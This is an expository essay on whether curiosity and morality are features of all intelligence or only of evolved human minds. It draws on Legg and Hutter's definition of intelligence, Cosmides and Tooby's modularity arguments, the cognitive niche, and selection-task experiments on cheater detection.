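# Human intelligence as a product of evolution, and whether curiosity and morality belong to all intelligence

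## What would make a trait a feature of all intelligence and not only of humans?

Human intelligence evolved by natural selection in one lineage of social primates. Humans are also curious, often about things of no practical use to them, and they have a moral sense, a disposition to judge conduct right or wrong and to be moved by those judgements. People speculating about life on other planets have long asked whether an intelligent being with a different history would share these traits, and work on artificial intelligence has given the question practical importance. In *SETI and Altruism* (Gilster and Cooper, 2020), a published conversation about the search for extraterrestrial civilisations, Gilster wonders in passing whether curiosity is "a universal trait of intelligence". The answer depends on what he means by "curiosity", "universal" and "intelligence".

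### Intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the artificial-intelligence researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would fit people, dogs, flies and machines. They settled on "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Legg and Hutter based their definition on what they found in common among definitions psychologists had offered. In these, an individual deals with something outside itself, succeeds or fails at some aim, and has to learn because it cannot know its surroundings fully in advance. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, intelligence is a matter of degree. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) records other definitions that emphasize other things, such as coping with too little knowledge and too few resources.

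Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of mental abilities, and they deliberately don't list those abilities. An earlier statement signed by 52 experts described intelligence as a capability that involves reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter don't dispute that list, but they allow that quite different abilities, including some that humans lack, could have the same effect. Memory and mental arithmetic once seemed like signs of a good mind, and both are easy for a computer.

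The definition requires a goal but doesn't specify which one. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar point, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby take up in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*. He argues that without some specification of goals, we could call a toadstool brilliant for being good at staying exactly where it is.

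This definition includes neither curiosity nor morality. Anyone who claims that all intelligent beings have one of these traits must therefore explain why a being that can achieve goals would also have that trait. If the definition included curiosity, the claim that all intelligent beings are curious would be true by definition and so uninformative.

### What natural selection leaves behind

*Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) describes three ingredients of natural selection: animals vary, they pass some of their variations on to their young, and some inherited variations lead to more young than others. Where food comes mostly from nut-bearing trees, finches whose beaks crack nuts well survive and breed more often than their neighbours, so over many generations the better beak becomes common. The process involves no foresight. Giraffes' necks became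 longer because giraffes that happened to have slightly longer necks left more descendants, not because any giraffe grew a longer neck in order to reach high leaves. Selection can also favour helping relatives, since they carry many of the same genes.

Traits that result from this process fall into three kinds. An adaptation exists because it helped ancestors reproduce, as the umbilical cord did by feeding the fetus. A by-product came along with an adaptation but did not itself help ancestors reproduce. The belly button is a by-product of the umbilical cord, and the whiteness of bones is a by-product of the calcium that makes them strong. Noise is random variation that neither helps nor harms. Buss and colleagues illustrate the three kinds with the bulb of a reading lamp. Giving light is the bulb's function, like an adaptation, while the heat it gives off is like a by-product, and the small,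 harmless irregularities in its glass are like noise.

The lightbulb comparison can be taken further, because a light-emitting diode gives the same light with far less heat. Most of a lightbulb's heat therefore comes from using a filament rather than from lighting a room. Similarly, a human trait that turns out to be a by-product might accompany all intelligence, or only the kind of brain that humans have.

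Biologists and psychologists disagree about how much of the mind is an adaptation and how much is a by-product. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that religion, reading, the fine arts, commerce and war were side effects of a large brain, and he called such by-products "a mountain to the adaptive molehill". Buss and colleagues answer that a by-product hypothesis needs evidence just as an adaptation hypothesis does. Its defender has to name the adaptation and explain why the by-product comes with it. Cosmides and Tooby count a trait as an adaptation only if it has many features improbably well suited to a problem that ancestors faced, and if there are reasons to rule out chance and a side effect of something else. A trait's function can also change over time. Feathers may have evolved to keep birds' ancestors warm and only later been used for flight.

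### Jobs and mechanisms

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued in 1982 that to fully understand an information-processing system, we must describe it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

The top level states what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. The total should not change if the goods are rung up in a different order or paid for in two piles. Together these conditions define addition, so multiplication would be the wrong operation even if the machine performed it perfectly. The middle level states the procedure, such as writing the numbers in Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which can vary. A child with a pencil can follow the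 same procedure as the register's wires and transistors, and W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman used Tinkertoy, a wooden construction set, to build a computer that could not lose at noughts and crosses.

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness*, apply this scheme to minds that evolved. To answer the top-level "why", they ask which recurring problem a system solved for an organism's ancestors and how solving it helped them reproduce. They complain that their colleagues study almost nothing but the "how", and they quote Marr's remark that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers, without first understanding aerodynamics. *Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena* similarly argues that the top level marks out the phenomenon whose mechanism an investigator then looks for.

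Marr's levels give us a distinction between a trait's job and its mechanism. The job is what the trait does for a mind, such as finding useful information. The mechanism is how a particular mind does that job, and it includes both the procedure and the hardware in Marr's levels. Flight shows that very different mechanisms can do the same job. To fly, anything heavier than air needs lift, an upward force that balances its weight. Birds get lift from feathered wings, bats from skin stretched over long fingers, insects from thin, boneless wings, and aeroplanes from metal wings and engines. A naturalist who had seen only birds might well have thought that flight required feathers.

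Researchers disagree about how tightly a job constrains the mechanism that does it. Marr held that his levels constrain one another only a little and that each leaves "a wide choice". Cosmides and Tooby stress the constraint more. They think very few programs can solve any given adaptive problem, even if the problem does not determine the program's structure uniquely. If Marr is right about minds in general, beings elsewhere could do everything human curiosity does without having anything a human would recognise as curiosity. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, some resemblance is more likely, at least where the problems are the same. Much also depends on how narrowly the job is described, because a narrower description fits fewer mechanisms. "Staying in the air" applies even to balloons, for example, but "catching mice in the dark without making a sound" comes close to describing an owl.

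### Ends and means

People want some things for their own sake and others only as a means. The essay *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), illustrates the difference with car doors. A driver opens the door to get into the car, and would think it strange to wish for a drug that made opening car doors delightful. A chess player protects pawns when that helps to win the game and needs no fondness for pawns. Both have an instrumental reason, meaning they act only because the action serves a further goal. Human curiosity is a drive, which is a motive to do something for its own sake. A person halfway through a puzzle wants the answer even if it has no use.

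People can have a drive without being motivated by the benefit that caused it to evolve. Humans enjoy fatty food for its own sake. Buss and colleagues explain this taste as an adaptation that ensured people's ancestors got enough calories, and it persists in industrial societies where excess fat does harm. Some behaviour looks purposeful but involves no wanting. A tick drops from its tree when it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off, so it usually lands on an animal it can feed on. Cosmides and Tooby point out that the circuit behind this behaviour runs directly from smell receptors to motor neurons and contains no representation of a goal. An observer therefore cannot tell from watching a creature investigate its surroundings whether it enjoys finding out, expects the knowledge to be useful, or merely has a reflex that keeps it moving.

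We can show from the usefulness of information that nearly every agent has an instrumental reason to gather it, but we need a further argument to show that the agent would love knowledge.

### Four strengths of "universal"

In the interview *Daniel Dennett Explores Darwinism and Outer Space*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers what humans could expect of another civilisation. He is confident that its members would agree that two and two make four, but doubts that they would count in tens, which he attributes to the number of human fingers. Eyesight is an intermediate case. Because it quickly provides information about distant objects, he expects it to evolve again and again wherever the atmosphere is transparent. He calls such solutions "Good Tricks". His examples suggest that claims of universality can vary considerably in strength.

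| Claim about a trait | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for any intelligence at all | Some way for perception to guide action | One intelligent agent without the trait |
| Useful for almost any goal | Arithmetic | A wide range of goals that the trait does nothing to serve |
| Likely in species that evolved under similar conditions | Eyes, under a transparent atmosphere | Many such species that never acquired it |
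| Peculiar to humans | Counting in tens | The same trait in an unrelated lineage |

A being can have some intelligence without being curious. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if the guess is right. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but a player who keeps count will notice if they are biased and change the guess. That player learns, and so shows a little intelligence, without looking for information, because the coins land in plain view whatever the guess. Most environments reveal less than this game does. As the range of environments widens, an agent that never looks for information will fail in more of them, so a high degree of intelligence probably does require some searching.

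The sentence is much easier to defend if it means "useful for almost any goal" and "curious" means only "ready to seek information". One condition for exploration to be useful is that the agent has enough time left to use what it learns, as another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows. One agent quickly finds an action that gives a reward of 0.9 a round and sticks to it. A second spends 80 rounds exploring, with an average reward of 0.2, before it finds an action that gives 1.0. After 100 rounds the explorer trails by 36 to 90, but after 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900.

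In the claim about species with a similar evolutionary past, "curious" can mean something closer to the drive. Yudkowsky and Soares think that animals probably evolved curiosity because knowledge sometimes turns out to be valuable in unforeseeable ways, and a species on another planet might have met the same problem and acquired a similar appetite. The full human form of curiosity also includes approval of one's own curiosity and a spark of kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the rubbish. Other minds could lack all of it and still investigate the world very well.

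The claim that any intelligent being would be moral changes in the same way, though its strongest version is harder to dismiss. Legg and Hutter's definition leaves the choice of goal open, so an agent that cared for nobody could still count as highly intelligent. Philosophers who believe that reason alone leads to morality would reply that such an agent was mistaken about its goals, and no definition of intelligence can settle that dispute. A familiar argument for the claim that morality is useful is that an agent that lies and cheats gets a bad reputation and loses chances to trade. This gives the agent an instrumental reason to keep its bargains as long as it needs partners and they can find out what it did, whereas a person with a moral sense has a reason to be honest even when nobody is looking.

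The claim that morality belongs to all intelligence is more plausible if it covers only species that faced problems similar to ours. Cosmides and Tooby argue that humans and their ancestors have engaged in social exchange, or cooperation for mutual benefit, for at least two million years, and that it occurs in every culture, in gift-giving, food-sharing and markets. They think natural selection builds mental machinery for exactly this kind of problem. Another intelligent species that lived by exchange might have evolved something similar, while a solitary one would have been less likely to. Particular ideals, such as honour or duty to one's parents, seem even less likely to be shared by other intelligent species.

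### Signs of intelligence or signs of ancestry

Most of what people say on this subject rests on one of two opposing intuitions. The first is that the traits humans prize are signs of intelligence itself. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial-intelligence research, defended a version of it in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He argued that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so every evolving intelligence will need symbols for objects, causes and goals. He also argued that it will discover certain ideas, such as arithmetic and causal reasoning, because they are so simple. He called his own arguments "very weak". Others extend the intuition to feelings and values. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this extension but state it fairly: a mind clever enough to understand another's pain would come to care about it, and a mind without a love of novelty would get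 stuck in a rut. The intuition deserves to be taken seriously because each argument starts with a job that really needs doing.

The other intuition is that human traits come from our ancestry. Yudkowsky illustrates it in an essay on the site Read the Sequences with a comic narrator who insists that any intelligent alien must walk upright on two legs with one knee each, since intelligence needs hands. Denning and Marino give a historical reason for the same intuition in *Thinking about Intelligence in the Universe*. They write that much of the speculation about minds elsewhere grew out of ancient ideas about the order of the cosmos, or out of the assumption that the universe resembles the Earth, and that it began long before anyone knew that human intelligence had evolved.

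Minsky's argument is strongest when applied to the functions a mind performs. Any agent that plans will need some way to represent causes, but it doesn't follow that the agent will enjoy working them out. Yudkowsky's parody is effective because everyone can compare different bodies, such as those of insects, which have six legs and external skeletons. Nobody has a comparable range of human-level minds, so the parody exposes a bad form of argument without showing that any particular mental trait is an accident. Dennett is wary of calling even the ten fingers an accident, and says that two hands with five digits each may be "a better trick than we realize".

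## Why would natural selection build a specialised mind, and what shaped ours?

Cosmides and Tooby distinguish two abilities that everyday speech calls "intelligence". Dedicated intelligence, such as a bat's sonar, is a system's skill at the particular set of problems it evolved to solve. A desert ant can wander far over bare ground in search of food and then walk home in a straight line, because its navigation suits exactly that task. Improvisational intelligence, as in the trick of the Trojan horse, is the ability to solve new problems using facts that may hold only locally or for a short time. A !Kung San hunter in the Kalahari tips his arrows with poison from a single local species of beetle, which is toxic only as a larva. Natural selection could not have adapted the human species to this beetle, because most people never lived near it.

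In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby argue that the mind contains hundreds or even thousands of specialised mechanisms, which account for most of what people do intelligently. They trace the idea to the psychologist William James, who argued in 1890 that humans behave more flexibly than other animals because they have more instincts. Each extra instinct deals with one more kind of problem, just as each extra program lets a computer do one more kind of work. Many philosophers and social scientists have instead assumed that humans lost most of their instincts during evolution and gained a general power to learn and reason. On this view, the mind starts out nearly blank, and a child learns a language, a fear of snakes and ideas about friendship through the same few processes.

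Evolutionary psychologists often call these mechanisms modules. The word has caused confusion because the philosopher Jerry Fodor had used it in 1983 for mental systems with typical features such as speed and automatic operation. *Modularity in Cognition* replies to critics that the main reason for talking about modules is functional specialisation, meaning that different parts of the mind do different jobs.

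### Different standards of success

One argument for specialisation is that different jobs need different tools. The body, for example, has one organ to pump blood and another to break down poisons. *Origins of domain specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994) gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A vervet should climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand up and search the grass if there is a snake nearby. If vervets used the same call for all three, listeners would not know what to do.

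This example shows only that specialised mechanisms work better. Cosmides and Tooby also make the stronger claim that a mind with only general-purpose mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive. Trial and error works only if the learner can tell an error from a success, and what counts as an error differs between parts of life. In evolutionary terms, having sex with a close relative is an error, but so is refusing to help that relative. A learner that discovered the rule "avoid relatives" when choosing a mate and applied it everywhere would fail to help its family.

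Giving the learner one overall goal, such as leaving as many grandchildren as possible, would not help, as Cosmides and Tooby (1995) explain in *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior*. Suppose somebody has to choose between eating fruit and eating faeces. The person cannot live the same life twice, once on each diet, and count the grandchildren. Watching other people does not solve the problem either, because their lives differ in countless other ways and the results arrive two generations too late. Smelling the food helps only because humans already have a mechanism that makes them find the smell of faeces disgusting. The same smell attracts female dung flies, which lay their eggs in dung.

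The argument is convincing about motives but less so about thinking. Nothing in a pile of dung determines whether an animal should approach it, so the animal needs some standard of its own, and animals that live differently will have different standards. But while a hungry person and a lonely person want different things, both might use the same memory and planning ability to get them. Cosmides and Tooby themselves describe motivation as the part of the mind that is most obviously hard to make general. They need further arguments to show that learning and reasoning are specialised too.

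### What one lifetime cannot teach

Some useful facts are almost impossible to discover in one lifetime. A child who had to learn about venomous snakes by experience might die from the first bite. Inbreeding makes harm more likely but not certain, so a woman who conceived a baby with a relative and then lost it could not know why. She could just as easily blame the father's eye colour or the time of day. Cosmides and Tooby think it is even harder for a sister to learn how much to help her brother. She cannot see from the results that she gave too much, and her relatives have their own evolutionary reasons to encourage her to give more than is good for her.

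Natural selection can adapt people to such patterns even if nobody notices them. Over thousands of generations, people who avoided the danger of mating with close kin left more descendants, who inherited their aversion to it. Cosmides and Tooby compare such built-in knowledge to a crib sheet. The argument applies only to patterns that lasted for a very long time, so it gives no reason to expect inborn knowledge of a particular beetle or trade route. It also doesn't establish how much built-in knowledge humans have.

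### Too many options

Cosmides and Tooby also argue that a mind without built-in assumptions would have too many possibilities to consider. Suppose an animal plans fifteen steps ahead and can choose among ten actions at each step. It then has 10^15 possible plans. If it could check a million plans a second, it would need about 32 years to check them all, and adding a sixteenth step would take more than 300 years. This rapid growth is called combinatorial explosion.

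When a tiger charges, a person could smile, turn a cartwheel or sing a song, and a mind with no assumptions about predators would have to consider all of these. A mechanism for escaping predators would limit the options to fleeing, fighting or hiding. If built-in knowledge cut the options at each of the fifteen steps from ten to three, the same animal could check all 3^15 plans, about 14 million, in 14 seconds.

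The calculation shows that a mind must have some way to ignore most of its options, but this need not be built-in knowledge about tigers. Dividing a problem into independent parts greatly reduces the number of plans to check, whatever the subject. If the fifteen steps fall into three independent stages of five steps each, every stage has 10^5 plans, so there are only 300,000 to check, which takes less than a third of a second. Cosmides and Tooby could reply that a planner must already know something about a problem to see where it divides. They point out that artificial-intelligence researchers had to give their programs a lot of knowledge about a subject before the programs could do anything useful in it.

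That was the state of the field in the 1990s. Large neural networks have since learned to write grammatical English with very little built-in knowledge of grammar, which weakens the claim that a general learner is bound to fail. But they train on far more text than any child hears, so they are much weaker evidence against the claim that an animal with one short childhood needs some built-in knowledge.

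### How a specialised mind could improvise

Cosmides and Tooby accept that people improvise, and they see this as a puzzle for their theory. Natural selection builds mechanisms for situations that recur over many generations, so it is hard to see how it could build one for exploiting situations that have never occurred before. They suspect that nobody has a full explanation yet.

Cosmides and Tooby's tentative answer begins with James's idea that a mind can have many instincts. Each specialised mechanism handles a narrow subject, but together they cover a wide range. An observer can think of the same man as a physical object, an animal, somebody's son or a person with beliefs, and a different mechanism processes each description. A situation may combine elements in a new way, but no single element is entirely new to such a mind. People should therefore improvise well with new arrangements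 of familiar things and get stuck with unfamiliar things, and Cosmides and Tooby think they do.

Using local facts is risky because they may not hold elsewhere. The mushrooms here may be edible, but a person who believes the same about the mushrooms three miles away could die. Cosmides and Tooby propose that the mind labels pieces of information to mark where each one holds, and they call this system of labels and rules a scope syntax. Some labels refer to a person's beliefs. Suppose Bo believes his arrows are at the camp, but a thief has hidden them near the stream. Somebody who knows this can predict that Bo will go to the camp, and can still fetch the arrows from the stream. Labels also make it safe to imagine things. A parent can picture a toddler reaching for a knife at the edge of the counter, and then move the knife, without remembering the imagined accident as real.

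A scope syntax would have to work in much the same way for mushrooms, arrows and knives, so it looks very like a general-purpose mechanism. Cosmides and Tooby think such mechanisms can be useful as long as specialised ones supply them with content and keep the number of options small.

They also expect that a mind that can improvise will, as a by-product, be able to work out how to pursue goals that serve no evolutionary purpose. Such a mind can adopt whatever intermediate goal happens to help, just as Zorro, the masked hero of adventure stories, plays the fool only to hide his identity. If they are right, the evolutionary history of a mind that improvises well is a poor guide to what it will do with its intelligence.

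### Changing environments

In *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (2005), Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald object that our ancestors often faced conditions that earlier generations had not met. They argue that selection therefore favoured general mechanisms, such as working memory and reasoning by analogy, which helped people reach their evolved goals in such conditions.

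A calculation with invented numbers clarifies the disagreement. Suppose a specialised mechanism brings in 10 units of food on days when the world fits its assumptions and nothing on other days, while a general learner brings in 6 units every day. If the world fits the assumptions on a fraction p of days, the specialist averages 10p units a day, so it does better only when p exceeds 0.6. Close relatives have been poor choices of mate for far longer than humans have existed, so p is close to 1 for choosing a mate who isn't a close relative. It could be much lower for finding food in a valley where nobody has lived before.

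Cosmides and Tooby reply to such arguments that a mechanism can spread only by solving problems that ancestors actually faced, not ones they might face later. This is true, but new situations can arise regularly. If a wandering species had to find unfamiliar food every few generations, coping with unfamiliar food was itself a recurring problem. Chiappe and MacDonald's objection therefore succeeds against the idea of a mind made only of narrow mechanisms, but Cosmides and Tooby do not defend that idea either. The two sides still disagree about how much general mechanisms contribute to human thinking, and only evidence about how people think can settle that.

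### Why humans share one design

Nearly all humans should have the same mixture of mechanisms, whatever that mixture is. Yudkowsky explains why in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). A complex adaptation needs many genes that work together. Suppose it needs six, and each occurs independently in ten per cent of the population. An individual's chance of having all six is 0.1^6, or one in a million, so the adaptation almost never works and selection has little to favour. An individual who did have all six would rarely pass on the full set, because sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents.

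Complex adaptations must therefore evolve step by step. One useful gene spreads until almost every member of the species has it, and then a second gene that depends on the first becomes reliably useful and spreads too. By the time an adaptation has dozens of parts, the whole species has some version of it. For example, birds of the same species may differ slightly in how smooth their feathers are, but they all have wings.

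Readers who commented on the essay pointed out exceptions. A gene can begin to spread when only a fifth of the population has the gene it depends on, as long as it doesn't harm those without that gene. Selection for it is five times weaker, but may still be strong enough for it to spread. Selection can also preserve several versions of a gene indefinitely if each is advantageous when rare. Yudkowsky makes an exception for differences between the sexes. Cosmides and Tooby add that people with the same mechanisms may behave very differently, since the mechanisms respond to each person's size, health and circumstances. The main point still holds for elaborate traits that depend on many genes.

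Yudkowsky's argument matters for claims about all intelligent beings because humans all inherited their brains from common ancestors, and so do not provide independent evidence. If every copy of a book has the same misprint, a reader should conclude that the copies came from one printing, not that the subject required the misprint. Jokes, stories, promises and sexual jealousy, which anthropologists expect to find in any culture they visit, could likewise be universal among humans whether they are essential to intelligence or only peculiarities of our ancestors.

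Exceptions among humans are more informative. If even one highly intelligent person lacked a trait, high intelligence would not require it, although the trait might still have helped intelligence evolve.

### The cognitive niche

Every animal has specialised mechanisms, so these alone do not explain why humans became so good at improvising. Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, lists some drawbacks of a large brain: it uses a lot of energy, makes birth more dangerous, and can be damaged by falls. Something must have made intelligence worth these drawbacks for our ancestors in particular.

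Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore suggested in 1987 that humans had entered a "cognitive niche", a way of life that depends on outwitting other species. Pinker develops their idea by arguing that, apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another living thing that has evolved defences against being eaten. Animals run or hide, and plants make poisons. Other species overcome these defences by evolving better weapons or stronger livers over many generations. Humans can invent a trap or a way of removing a poison within one lifetime, and the animals and plants they eat cannot evolve fast enough to respond.

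Pinker illustrates this with an anthropologist's account of how the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunt armadillos in their burrows. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its entrance. They light a slow-burning crust from an old termite nest and fan the smoke inside. When smoke rises from the other entrances, the hunters seal them with earth. Then they listen for the animal with their ears to the ground, and dig. Once, after digging several holes and finding nothing, a hunter knotted a vine and twirled it down the tunnel, and the others found the armadillo by digging where they heard the knot.

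The hunters needed ingenuity, one another's help and some knowledge from earlier generations. Pinker argues that reasoning, cooperation and language evolved together, each making the others more valuable. He estimates that a typical English speaker can produce at least 10^20 sentences, because there are about ten possible words at each position. Multiplying choices in this way overwhelms a planner, but it lets a speaker describe almost any event. Data on hunter-gatherers also fit the theory. Men consume more calories than they produce until they are 18, and their production peaks at 32, stays high until 45 and then slowly declines. Such a long apprenticeship is worthwhile only in a species with a long life.

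Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, did not believe it could explain philosophy or mathematics, since early humans had no use for them. Pinker answers that people use metaphor to think about abstract subjects with mechanisms that evolved for dealing with objects, places and other people. On that account, mathematics is a by-product of abilities that helped our ancestors get food.

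### Rivals and teachers

According to the social brain hypothesis, the hardest problems our ancestors faced came from one another. Members of a large group have to keep track of allies, rivals and debts, and when one individual becomes more cunning, life gets harder for the rest. In the 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, tends to make up a larger share of the brain in primates that live in larger groups. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), by Alex DeCasien and colleagues, later challenged this hypothesis with a comparison of more than 140 primate species. Cosmides and Tooby agree that humans have specialised mechanisms for social life, but they do not think social competition is a sufficient explanation for human intelligence. In their view, the understanding of cause and effect that hunter-gatherers use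 to get food is as unusual among animals as human social skill.

Researchers who emphasise cultural learning think the cognitive niche hypothesis overstates the role of individual ingenuity. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue in *The cultural niche* (2011) that no individual is clever enough to work out everything people need to know to live in even one habitat. European explorers have starved in parts of the Arctic where the Inuit lived successfully, not because they were less intelligent but because they lacked techniques that had accumulated over many generations. If this is the main explanation, selection favoured people who were good at learning from others, and what they learned made them look individually brilliant.

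Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues tested a form of this hypothesis in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging quantities. The children and the chimpanzees succeeded on these about 68 per cent of the time, and the orangutans 59 per cent. Other tasks were social, such as learning a solution by watching somebody or using a gesture to find a reward. The children succeeded on these about 74 per cent of the time, and the apes only 33 to 36 per cent.

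If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led on both kinds of task. But Frans de Waal and colleagues pointed out that the experimenters were human, so only the children were tested by their own species. The children had also spent more than two years in human families, so the experiment cannot separate what they had inherited from what they had learned.

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner modelled an individual that divides its energy between growing its brain, growing the rest of its body and reproducing. A larger brain uses more energy but provides skills for obtaining it. They varied the mixture of problems that these skills had to solve and looked for the one that would produce adults with human-sized brains and bodies. The best match was 60 per cent individual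 struggle with the environment, 30 per cent cooperation against the environment and 10 per cent competition between groups. Competition between individuals contributed almost nothing. This result counts against the social brain hypothesis, but it depends on the model's assumptions about how skill affects the energy an individual obtains.

The two studies measured different things, which may be why they seem to favour different explanations. Herrmann and colleagues looked at what young humans do better than apes, and González-Forero and Gardner looked at what benefits could have outweighed the disadvantages of a large brain. Both results would make sense if children used their social skills to learn how to get food, and González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have strongly promoted brain growth. Human intelligence would then owe much to teaching and imitation, which a species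 with solitary young could not have relied on.

### Testing stories about the past

Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin complained in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979) that biologists were too ready to accept any plausible story about what a trait was for. This is a fair criticism of claims about why our ancestors in particular became intelligent. Pinker concedes that such questions are difficult and perhaps impossible to answer precisely, because humans are so unusual that a statistical test would have no comparable species to use. Researchers can still study smaller differences in intelligence between other species, or look for signs of selection in the human genome.

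Claims about what a mechanism does are easier to test, because a mechanism that fits one set of conditions should fail in others. A banana looks yellow at noon and at sunset, although the light at sunset is much redder. Cosmides and Tooby explain that human vision evolved to correct for natural changes in daylight. It does not correct for the sodium lamps in car parks, under which red, green and blue cars all look a muddy brown. A critic could answer that some sodium lamps give light of almost a single colour, which carries too little information for any visual system to correct, so the failure is not evidence about how human vision evolved.

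Research on how children learn grammar provides a better test. Some theories of learning work only if adults regularly correct children's grammar, but recordings of conversations show that parents rarely do. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that any theory that depends on correction must be false. This result rules out one alternative to a specialised mechanism for grammar, but it does not establish that children have such a mechanism.

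### Human limits

Whichever account of its origins is right, human thought also developed under limits. Thomas Griffiths, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) that these limits explain much of what seems distinctive about it. People have short lives, so they have to learn quickly from a few examples. Each person has only one brain, so people break large problems into smaller ones. Because people can't copy thoughts directly into each other's heads, they have to communicate through narrow channels such as speech, and they need teaching and culture to build on what others have learned.

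Other minds need not have the same limits. A computer can learn from more data than a person could take in over many lifetimes. Engineers can add processors to it and copy everything it has learned to another machine. A mind like this would have less need to learn quickly from a few examples, and less need for anything like a school.

The limit on computation is harder to escape. If there are ten options at each step, a machine that is a thousand times faster can plan only three steps further ahead in the same time. Any mind with finite resources will therefore have to ignore most of its options, and dividing problems into parts is likely to be useful well beyond our species.

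## How specialised is the human mind, on the evidence?

If natural selection gave humans specialised ways of reasoning, people should reason better about some subjects than about others, even when the logic is the same. Most tests of this prediction have used the selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, G, 7 and 8. Participants have to say which cards they would need to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other".

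The right answer is the A and the 8. The A might have a number other than 7 on its back, and the 8 might have an A. The G doesn't matter because the rule covers only cards with an A. The 7 can't break the rule, which allows other letters to go with a 7. Only about 10 per cent of people get this right, as Sperber, Cara and Girotto report in *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (1995). Most choose the A and the 7, or only the A.

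These choices are more sensible than they look. Suppose the A and the 8 each have an even chance of breaking the rule, independently of each other. Someone who checks only the A will misjudge the rule only when the 8 breaks it and the A doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time. Choosing the 7 can make sense too. Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, argue that people pick the cards they expect to be most informative. Suppose one card in ten has an A and one in five has a 7. If the rule is true, half of the 7s have an A on the back, but if letters and numbers are unrelated, only a tenth do. Turning over the 8 is less informative, because none of the 8s have an A on the back if the rule is true, and only a tenth do if letters and numbers are unrelated.

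### Looking for cheats

Some versions of the puzzle are much easier. When participants play a police officer enforcing the rule that beer drinkers must be over 19, most correctly check the person drinking beer and the person who is under age. Psychologists at first thought that people did well because the rule was familiar. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, argued instead that cooperation for mutual benefit can evolve only if the cooperators notice who takes a benefit without giving anything in return, so humans should have a specialised procedure for detecting cheats.

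To rule out familiarity as the explanation, she invented strange cultures with strange rules. One rule was that if a man eats cassava root, his face must be tattooed. In one story, cassava root was a rationed benefit, and a man needed the tattoo to qualify for it. In another, tattooed and untattooed men lived in different places and perhaps ate whatever grew nearby. Each experiment had 24 Harvard undergraduates. In the first, 75 per cent chose correctly when the rule was a law about a benefit, and 21 per cent when it was a description. In the second, which replaced the laws with private deals, the figures were 71 and 25 per cent. When the rules were familiar descriptions of how people travel, only 46 and 38 per cent chose correctly in the two experiments.

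To test whether the stories about exchange simply helped people to think logically, Cosmides reversed the rule to read "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Logically, only a tattooed man who doesn't eat cassava breaks this rule, but a cheat is still an untattooed man who eats it. In two experiments with reversed rules, 67 and 75 per cent of participants picked the two cards that could reveal a cheat. Across both, only one of the 48 participants gave the logical answer.

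What counts as cheating also depends on whose side a person takes. Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug (1992) used the rule that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. Of the participants who took the employee's side, 75 per cent looked for people who had worked at the weekend and received no day off. Of those who took the employer's side, 61 per cent looked for people who had taken a day off without working at the weekend.

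People in these experiments were clearly looking for cheats and not for exceptions to a logical rule. They may not have needed a special mechanism to do so, since anybody who understands a deal knows what each side owes the other, however the deal is phrased.

### Making exceptions relevant

Sperber and his colleagues explain the results by how people understand language. A listener works out just enough of what a remark implies to see its point. The rule about A and 7 suggests that some cards have both, so people turn over the A and the 7. But sometimes the point of an "if" sentence is to deny something. When Peter wants to buy cheap champagne and Mary replies, "If it's real champagne, then it's expensive," he will think at once of the cheap real champagne she is ruling out. Somebody who understands the puzzle's rule as a denial will look for a card that combines an A with a number other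 than 7, and so will choose the right cards.

Sperber and colleagues predicted that people could solve the puzzle on any subject if exceptions were easy to imagine and mattered in the story. In one experiment, the ruler of an imaginary free-market country claims that it has no serious economic problems. Half of the 40 participants read his claim that everyone of working age has a job, and 70 per cent of them chose correctly. An exception would be an unemployed person, a familiar figure whose existence would embarrass the ruler. The other half read the same story with the claim that everyone over 65 is without a job, and only 25 per cent of them chose correctly.

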